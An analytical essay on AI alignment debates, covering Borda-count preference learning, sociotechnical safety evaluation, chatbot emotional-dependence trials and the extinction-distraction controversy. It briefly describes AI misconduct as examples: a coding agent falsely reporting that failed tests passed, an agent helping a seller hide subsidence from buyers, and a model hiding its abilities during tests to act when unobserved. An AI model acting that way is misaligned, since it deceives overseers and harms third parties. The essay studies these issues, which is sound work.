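Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The procedure adjusts the scores until the share of comparisons each response is predicted to win matches the share it actually won. A response that wins more often overall therefore scores higher, whichever responses it beat.

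Suppose five annotators compare three answers to the question of whether assisted dying should be legal. Answer A argues that it should be, answer B explains both sides, and answer C declines to discuss the subject. Three annotators support legalisation and rank the answers A, B, C. The other two oppose it and rank them B, C, A. An answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place:

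| Answer | Points from three supporters | Points from two opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (argues for legalisation) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B (explains both sides) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C (declines to answer) | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Answer A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins every pairwise majority. B nevertheless wins the Borda count. If we fit the reward model's formula to these choices, we can see it getting the key comparison backwards:

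| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The actual and predicted figures for A both add up to 120%, as the procedure requires. B scores higher than A because everyone prefers B to C. Without C among the options, A would have won by three votes to two. So the result depends on whether developers offered annotators an answer that nobody ranks first.

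The annotators also have a reason to lie. If two of A's three supporters pretended to like B least, A would still have 6 points but B would have only 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that anyone who understands the voting rule could try to influence a model in this way.

B may still be the right answer. Many people would want a chatbot to explain both sides of such a question, and B is nobody's last choice. Whether it is better than A may depend on how strongly people feel. If the supporters only slightly prefer A and the opponents find it deeply offensive, B does more good overall. But comparisons record only which answer someone prefers, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method relying only on such comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit.

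They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US financial aid for low-income students. Preference learning would therefore teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which would be slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harm the students who need the money. Ranking answers by average benefit would keep the information in, but this is also risky because it gives more influence to people with extreme preferences.

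The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs of responses and a reward model that can assign any scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that training differs from an election because a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes while developers are collecting the data. We therefore can't predict exactly what a commercial chatbot will say by counting Borda points. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking matches average benefit when disagreements are just random noise that affects every option alike. The voting rule matters most when groups of people disagree consistently, as they do about assisted dying. Developers could replace Borda count with a different rule, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* stresses that every method of learning from preferences implies some rule for making collective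 decisions.

The same problem can make a model less safe. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which annotators had picked the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on all the comparisons preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Training only on the harmlessness judgements cut this to 3.7%, but the resulting model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

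Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each response a range of possible scores, which is wider when judgements conflict more. When they ranked responses by the lowest score in the range, the best model scored the harmful response higher for only 13.4% of jailbreaks and was almost as good at judging helpfulness as the original. This is a useful technical improvement, but it also changes whose judgement counts. Ranking by the lowest score makes sense for bomb-making instructions, but if developers applied it to everything, a small group could block any answer it strongly disliked.

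### How far does each argument reach?

The questions can arguably be kept separate despite the Borda example. Christiano defined alignment in terms of an operator, and a chatbot's operator could be the company that runs it. The company could choose Borda count, majority rule or any other rule, and an aligned system would try to follow it. Which rule the company ought to choose would be a separate question.

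This reply shows that the two questions are logically distinct, but not that the normative question can wait. The company can build the system without knowing which values should win, but it needs some voting rule before it can train on its annotators' judgements. The reply also doesn't address the company's power over everyone else. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has concentrated on "one-to-one" cases, with a single human operator, and has neglected systems that affect many people.

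How much moral theory engineers need therefore depends on the problem. Suppose a coding agent reports that its software passed every test when several tests failed. Almost any operator would want to know, whatever their politics or religion. Researchers may disagree about whether a simplified summary is deceptive, but they have plenty of clear cases to work on. Christiano's separation makes sense for problems like this. People who care mainly about fairness need this research too, since there is little point in agreeing on fair principles for a system that only pretends to follow them.

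A system that never deceives its operator may still deceive other people on the operator's behalf. For example, an AI agent selling a house could be honest with the owner while helping him hide subsidence from buyers. Somebody has to weigh the owner's wishes against the buyers' interests to decide whether the agent should refuse.

Choosing a chatbot's default responses for millions of people requires even more moral judgement. Users want different answers about assisted dying, for example, and refusing to answer would favour users who don't want it to answer. The company could reduce the conflict by letting each user choose a setting, but this would not help when one user's choice harms someone else, or when users want things that the company should not provide to anyone.

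### Choosing principles when people disagree

Gabriel calls alignment a political problem because developers could not convince everyone of a moral theory, even if they found the true one. Programming it into machines would impose their views on people who reasonably disagreed, so he does not think developers should look for a theory to program in. He instead considers three ways to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

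One approach is to start from principles that people already share, such as human rights, which people from many cultures support for different reasons. People agree most on rights against violence and other serious harms, but these rights leave many questions open. In the debate about assisted dying, for example, one side can appeal to a right to life and the other to a right to control one's own body. Gabriel also discusses an analysis of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, and private companies had produced more of them than any other kind of organisation.

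Another approach is to imagine what principles people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and probably to remain under human control, and that they might give priority to the people who are worst off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) adds that the public can assess principles more easily than a huge dataset of individual choices. But the agreement is imaginary, so somebody has to say what people behind the veil would choose, and others may dispute it.

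The remaining approach is to ask people and combine their answers. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that any rule for ranking options from individual rankings violates at least one condition that seems reasonable. Under the Borda count, for example, adding an unpopular third option can change which of two others wins. Gabriel sees more promise in discussing and voting on broad principles than in adding up preferences case by case, because a vote can give principles a legitimacy that a good argument alone cannot. But people would first need to agree on who can vote and how.

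In the later paper *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that an AI system is aligned when it follows principles that result from fair processes. They criticise both alignment with human intentions and the common formula that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that neither gives enough guidance when a system's actions affect several parties, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify those actions to the people affected. On their account, an agent selling a house could do exactly what the owner wanted and still be misaligned, because the buyers have claims too.

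Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose seeking agreement on a smaller scale, with each AI system following standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. People who disagree about morality in general may still agree about what makes a good tutor or a good estate agent. This seems easier than finding principles for all AI, but it helps least with general-purpose assistants, which can take on almost any role. For these, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant, but people are likely to disagree about what that ideal requires on the most controversial subjects.

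In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI do not meet these standards. They conclude that when reasonable people disagree, none of the three gives enough reason to think that a model's answer is right, or enough political legitimacy to justify giving it anyway. Their argument is about morally controversial outputs, so it does little to undermine using the same methods to stop a coding agent from lying about its tests.

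Even principles that everyone accepted would leave some decisions open. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites recent findings that in a substantial portion of preference data, the principles either conflict or favour neither response, so somebody has to interpret them. A deployed model makes similar judgements each time it responds. Razeghi shows that an audit of a fixed collection of responses can miss alignment failures if the model responds differently in use.

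## Can a system be made safe by studying the model alone?

A model that gives good answers in an audit can still do harm when people use it. Critics of technical AI safety research conclude that nobody can establish a system's safety by studying the model alone. They are mostly right, although tests of a model can show that it is dangerous and can sometimes rule out a particular harm. Such tests usually can't show that people will be safe once an organisation puts the model to work.

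In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical safety agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, including those already present. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models. AI companies said they were investing heavily in safety research, but were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

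### Why a reliable model can still be unsafe

A model's output, such as a false match in a police search, usually harms someone only if a person or another machine acts on it and nobody steps in. Whether this happens depends on who uses the model, what they gain from it and who checks their work. The same model can therefore be safe in one organisation and dangerous in another, and nobody could distinguish the two cases by measuring the model alone.

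*The Missing Variable* sets out a traditional definition of risk that makes this easier to see. *The Missing Variable* (2025) gives risk as a list of possible accidents:

*R* = {⟨*s<sub>i</sub>*, *f<sub>i</sub>*, *c<sub>i</sub>*⟩}

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is an accident scenario, *f<sub>i</sub>* is how likely it is, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the harm it could do. Testing a model helps estimate some of the likelihoods. It is much less useful for estimating the harm, and it gives no information about scenarios nobody thought to test.

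In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies ideas from system safety, a branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system, including its operators and managers. He argues that many people confuse safety with reliability. Reliability is a property of a component, so engineers can measure it in a model. But a very reliable face-recognition system is unsafe when malicious people use it to persecute others. Conversely, airlines safely use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because pilots get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

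Making a model more reliable can make a system less safe. Suppose a hospital's software misreads 2% of scans and doctors catch 95% of its mistakes, so one patient in 1,000 gets a wrong result. A new version misreads only 0.5% of scans, but the doctors come to trust it and catch only half of its mistakes. Now one patient in 400 gets a wrong result, two and a half times as many as before.

Dobbe goes further and says that without a context of use, nobody can make any claim about safety. That seems too strong. If a model cannot give useful instructions for making a nerve agent, even a malicious user cannot get them from it. A capability test could rule out this harm in every context, but only if it found everything the model could do, which is difficult. The International AI Safety Report, to which Dobbe was responding, concluded that existing tests often miss hazards because test conditions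 differ from the real world.

### What went wrong in four real cases

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares failures of real products with three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described.

Two of the cases concern safe exploration, the problem of a system doing harm while it learns. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida because its software did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but did not, and the NTSB named over-reliance on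 automation as a key cause.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that both accidents happened mainly because people did not engage with the safety features, not because the features failed technically. This fits the Uber case better than the Tesla one, where the NTSB also found that Autopilot did not monitor the driver's attention well, which is partly an engineering fault. In both cases, software that recognised the obstacle would probably have prevented the death. An accident with several causes can be prevented in several ways, so these findings don't rule out that better models would have helped.

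Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with a lawsuit against Netflix over the exposure of subscribers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a robot breaks a vase against its designers' wishes, whereas Netflix stood to gain from the practice that put its subscribers at risk. Subscribers could sue because American law gives video records unusually strong protection, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that protection.

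Their example of scalable oversight is a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system relied on guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

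Four hand-picked cases can't show how often AI systems fail for organisational reasons. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026; AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy) draws a similar lesson from older disasters. It argues that people will always make some bad decisions, but that these lead to accidents only when the structure of the system allows it.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the most common kind of method was a new algorithm tested on data. They see this work as a natural extension of traditional safety engineering, and it does extend the part of that tradition concerned with reliable components. But Dobbe objects that the reliability of components stopped being a good guide to safety once software made systems very complex.

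### Who will use the safety research?

Technical safety results can be misused. A model that follows its user's instructions will do so for an oppressive government as readily as for a doctor. Tools for seeing inside a model can reveal a dangerous flaw, but they also help developers build more powerful models sooner. Companies have a strong commercial reason to adopt any method that makes a model do what customers want. Researchers who hope to make the world safer therefore have to predict who will use their results and how.

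Some people whose main worry is human extinction also make this argument. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, the speaker asks what would happen if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter. Many people would start exploiting gaps in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. Models that faithfully served every user might have a similar effect, and models that served only their developers would concentrate power in a few companies.

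The talk also describes a company's incentive to take risks that fall almost entirely on other people. For example, a system might earn a company a billion dollars but have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 8,000 deaths. Partial progress on alignment could increase the danger for a while, because badly aligned systems are not worth selling, but as alignment improves, a system becomes useful enough to sell before anyone knows whether it is trustworthy.

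Alignment research still matters because a disobedient model can be dangerous even with well-meaning people in charge, whereas an obedient one does harm only if someone misuses it. Which danger is greater depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be, and we can't answer that question with sociology.

### Three layers of testing

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the sociotechnical argument into a plan for testing. They proposed three layers of evaluation, each covering more of the setting in which people use a model.

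Misinformation shows how the layers differ. Weidinger and colleagues mention an AI-generated image that spread on Twitter and led several news outlets to report, falsely, that there had been an explosion at the Pentagon. The US stock market briefly fell. Each layer would raise different questions about such an image:

| Layer | What researchers study | Questions about the Pentagon image |
|---|---|---|
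| Capability | The model, its training data and its outputs | Can the model make a convincing picture of an explosion? |
| Human interaction | People who use the model or see its outputs | Do people believe the picture, and does a label saying it is synthetic change their minds? |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, the economy and the environment | Do newsrooms check it before they report it? Do false reports reduce trust in real ones? |

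If the model could not make a convincing picture, it would have passed at the first layer, and the other layers would hardly have been needed. But a model that can make one is not necessarily dangerous, because with clear labels and careful newsrooms the picture might have fooled hardly anyone. Researchers don't have to work through the layers in order, and effects can run in both directions. For instance, annotators' opinions shape what a model later produces.

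When Weidinger and colleagues collected the existing evaluations of generative AI in October 2023, they found that most were at the capability layer. Three-quarters tested only text. Four tested audio and none tested video, even though one set of experiments had found that people believe synthetic misinformation more readily on video.

### Testing people as well as outputs

Emotional reliance on a chatbot develops in a person over time, so researchers cannot measure it by reading the chatbot's answers. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the participant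 liked.

At the end they measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5. The figures below are regression coefficients that adjust for participants' earlier scores. A negative number means a better outcome.

| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
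| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time with the chatbot each day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

People who spent more time with the chatbot also socialised less with other people, but this is only a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led some of them to talk more. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues accept that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

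The results for voice need care too, because they compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. Voice made people talk for longer, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text. If extra time does increase dependence, some or all of the advantage of voice could disappear in ordinary use.

Even so, the trial gives a good reason to study people directly. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify the chatbot's messages, and it rated 47% of the text version's as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The text chatbot also reminded people of the value of human relationships more often. For the same amount of use, its users ended up lonelier and more dependent than users of either voice, although someone who looked only at outputs would probably have called it the healthiest version. The differences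 were small, and nobody knows whether the warm language caused them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of warmth more directly. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. Kirk and colleagues used one to make five versions of the Llama 3.1 model, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

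At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 percentage points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. But the friendlier versions made people about six points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. They warn that developers who train models on people's immediate reactions will overestimate how much people like this friendliness in the long run.

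The experiment supports both sides of the argument. The trait rose steadily as the researchers turned it up, but attachment was highest at moderate settings, and they could learn this only by studying people. They could run such a precise experiment only because of technical research into how models work internally. Developers could use the same technique to make a chatbot less likely to encourage attachment.

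There is less evidence at the systemic layer. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that policies aimed at companion apps therefore miss much of the problem. It reports that 28 days of short personal conversations with an AI made people 10.3% less inclined to seek support from humans and 11.6% more inclined to seek it from AI.

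*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year. It linked using the service for companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey, and participants had chosen to use the service rather than being assigned to it. Statistical corrections can only partly make up for these problems. These studies also measure individuals, so they can't show what happens to friendships or communities when millions of people turn to chatbots.

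### When safeguards conflict

A warm chatbot may encourage dependence, while a more distant one may fail to support someone in distress. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the chatbot failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages when it used a neutral voice, compared with 8.3% when it used an engaging one. A team that works on only one of these problems could make the other worse.

Filters for toxic language create a similar conflict. Weidinger and colleagues note that such filters can remove a disproportionate amount of content from some groups. Suppose a filter blocks 1% of harmless messages from one group and 5% from another, and the developers make it stricter to catch more abuse. Those rates might rise to 2% and 10%. If the developers measured only how much abuse got through, they would see a clear improvement and overlook the people whose harmless messages were blocked.

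Privacy can conflict with both accuracy and fairness. The laws that protected patients' records also blocked access to data that might have made Watson's advice more useful. Raji and Dobbe point out that developers need millions of faces to train and test face recognition properly, and that collecting them violates many people's privacy. But without photographs of many kinds of people, nobody could find out that a system fails on some of them.

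These examples don't show how common such conflicts are, but they are a good reason for safety and ethics researchers to work together. When each field measures only the harm it specialises in, neither is likely to notice the harm its own remedy does. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest conflicts between safeguards as one topic for joint research.

A workshop at Stanford in November 2023 brought the two groups together. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a talk there by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who used a theorem from technical safety research to argue for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that optimises only some of the things its user cares about will eventually sacrifice the rest, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for the user.

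Hadfield-Menell's idea was to substitute different people for the things that one user cares about. Suppose a website's moderators divide 100 hours equally between two languages. An automated scheduler then tries to minimise complaints, but counts only those in English. It will keep moving hours to English until the other language has none. Speakers of that language lose the moderation they already had, which is worse than missing out on an improvement.

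Some of the audience doubted that the proof applies to real systems, because it assumes that different interests are independent. For example, if the worst offenders post in both languages, better moderation in English could help everyone. The argument still shows that ignoring a group is not neutral when that group competes with others for the same resources.

### Dangers that institutions cannot repair

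The sociotechnical argument is less convincing when applied to loss of control. Pilots can tolerate inaccurate weather forecasts because they have other sources of information and time to change course. But if a capable model hid its abilities during tests and acted only when nobody could stop it, its managers, users and regulators would all be relying on false information, and they might get no second chance. They would need to understand the model to know whether it was deceiving them, because better procedures would not reveal this.

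Defenders of the sociotechnical approach can reply that people still decide whether to build such a model, what to connect it to and when to shut it down. The speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety* thinks society may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time. The reply is fair, but it implies that institutions would be avoiding the technical problem rather than solving it. They would also need technical evidence to know when it was safe to proceed.

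Technical researchers also have to concede that a reliable test for deception would protect nobody if a company in a hurry ignored the result. Uber, for example, had a way to check on its operators but rarely used it.

### Is the approach too broad to use?

"Sociotechnical" doesn't always mean the same thing. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) includes bureaucracy, labour, social conventions and power among the forces that determine a technology's safety. *The Missing Variable* uses a definition closer to engineering, which covers how operators, organisations, working practices and technology depend on each other. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that "sociotechnical AI safety" and its implications need further investigation.

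Work labelled "sociotechnical" can still be conventional. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) identifies 32 papers that treat alignment as getting a model to keep to safety rules, often while someone is trying to trick it. The "social" part is usually a set of standards, which researchers often take from existing datasets without checking whether they suit the people who will use the model. Safety engineering has more precise definitions of the term, but the label alone doesn't show that anyone studied people or institutions. Even *Unsafe at any AUC* acknowledges that the boundary between a system and its environment is often hard to define firmly.

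A broad approach can also be hard to act on. Developers can improve a model's test score, but they can't reform newsrooms. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that systemic effects are difficult to measure and that some may not be known until after a model's release. Starting with a particular loss that people want to prevent can make the task more manageable. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a workshop talk by Shalaleh Rismani on a hazard analysis method that does this. The method narrows the inquiry, but people still have to agree on which losses matter.

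In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2024), Curtis, Iyer and colleagues make 15 proposals, most of which came from discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They recommend studying AI accidents in their social context, finding ways to support whistleblowers and checking reward models. They also want better tools for interpreting models, so they see sociotechnical research as adding to technical work, not replacing it.

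The research agenda left out proposals that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That makes sense, but it limits what the agenda can achieve. If the NTSB was right about Uber, the company mainly needed its managers to use the monitoring they already had.

General-purpose models pose the hardest practical problem, because nobody can study every setting where people will use them. Dobbe adds that software has no physical limits to keep it simple, so companies tend to patch faults with more software when they should redesign the system. He concludes that organisations doing safety-critical work should often choose simpler models built for the job. A hospital could follow this advice, but it would do little for people who already confide in a general-purpose chatbot, since no organisation chose that use for them.

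## Do the two agendas compete for attention and support?

Many critics of AI safety research object less to its methods than to the attention it gets. They argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. Their claim implies that present harms would get more attention if people talked less about catastrophe. The best experiments suggest that the claim is mostly wrong about ordinary readers. It is more plausible for legislation, though the evidence there is much more limited. Some safety researchers have the opposite worry, that adding bias and other social harms to "safety" will weaken work on preventing catastrophe.

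### Four versions of the distraction claim

The claim became prominent in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

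The journal *Nature* took a similar position in an editorial that June, and AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces its two main arguments. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that a narrow group of executives and technologists comes to dominate the debate. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Bender contrasted imagined extinction with wrongful arrests, discrimination in health care and wage theft by management software. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors also blamed journalists for inviting people to predict distant disasters, according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

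These critics have different kinds of attention in mind, and each version of the claim needs its own evidence:

| Version | What would count as evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about bias or lost jobs after hearing about extinction |
| News coverage | Editors run fewer stories about present harms when they run more about extinction |
| Research money | Funders turn down work on present harms to pay for work on catastrophe |
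| Legislation | Lawmakers drop or delay rules on present harms while they deal with catastrophe |

The two agendas can compete for one kind of attention or support but not another. For example, voters might worry about deepfakes as much as ever while a committee with time for only one bill chooses a different subject.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first version. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*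 so that only the topic would differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the estimated effect of the existential headlines. Because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, they adjusted the P values for the number of tests. A low P value means chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect.

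| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (P < 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

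The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about anything else. Every group in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that favours the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is good evidence against a large fall. The studies did ask the question differently, since each person rated one statement of each kind in Study 2 and all of them in Study 3. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, a much smaller effect than critics had in mind. Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than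 her article's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The main limitation is that the two kinds of risk did not compete for anything scarce in the experiment. Reading about extinction did not stop anyone from reading about deepfakes, and the questionnaire reminded everyone of both. A front page has limited space, so a story about extinction may displace one about a biased hiring tool, and readers can't worry about a case they never hear of. A regulator's staff and a funder's budget are also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

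Campaigners may prompt more public action by talking about present harms than about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

Experts do not divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralised power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so there was some agreement, but no single risk dominated.

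### Editors, funders and lawmakers

There is no comparable experiment for the other three versions, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, the argument is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

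Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives are prominent in many industries' policy debates, and tobacco and energy executives usually played the risks down. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks.

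Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". That seems a fair verdict on the critics' evidence, but the paper's own evidence doesn't show that the claim is false. The governor's decisions show that a politician can act on deepfakes while extinction is in the news, but they don't show what else he and the legislature might have done with the time. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, judging by Google searches, and that ethics organisations were still getting money. But ChatGPT was making people more interested in AI generally, so interest in ethics might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Grunewald's review is now mainly useful as history. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

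Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about current harms might fund work to remove bias from training data, which could do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They think such conflicts are limited because attention can grow. It probably can over several years, but a parliamentary committee has limited time in any given month.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that the usual list of immediate harms doesn't adequately describe what AI may do to poorer countries either. People in those countries could therefore lose out whichever agenda gets more support.

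### When is a shift of attention a distraction?

Even if concern about extinction takes attention from present harms, it is a distraction only if those harms deserve the attention more. A doctor who leaves a patient with a sprained ankle to treat a heart attack is not being careless. The philosopher Huw Price criticized the *Nature* editorial on roughly these grounds. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

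Price uses commercial flying as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, there is about one accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests that we should accept no greater risk from an AI that could destroy humanity. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, which is 500,000 times higher. Such estimates are little better than guesses, but even if this one were thousands of times too high, the risk would still exceed Price's standard.

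Under Price's principle, we should take the risk seriously, but how to spend the next million pounds also depends on how much good the money would do. For example, researchers might know how to fix a biased hiring tool this year but have no idea how to make a superintelligence safe. Price accepts that resources are limited and recommends that one community deal with both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise want people to discuss both.

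### Would a wider "safety" be weaker?

Some safety researchers fear definitions of safety as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, which covers bias as well as bioterrorism. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure that banks' AI lends fairly. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, likewise advised people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes.

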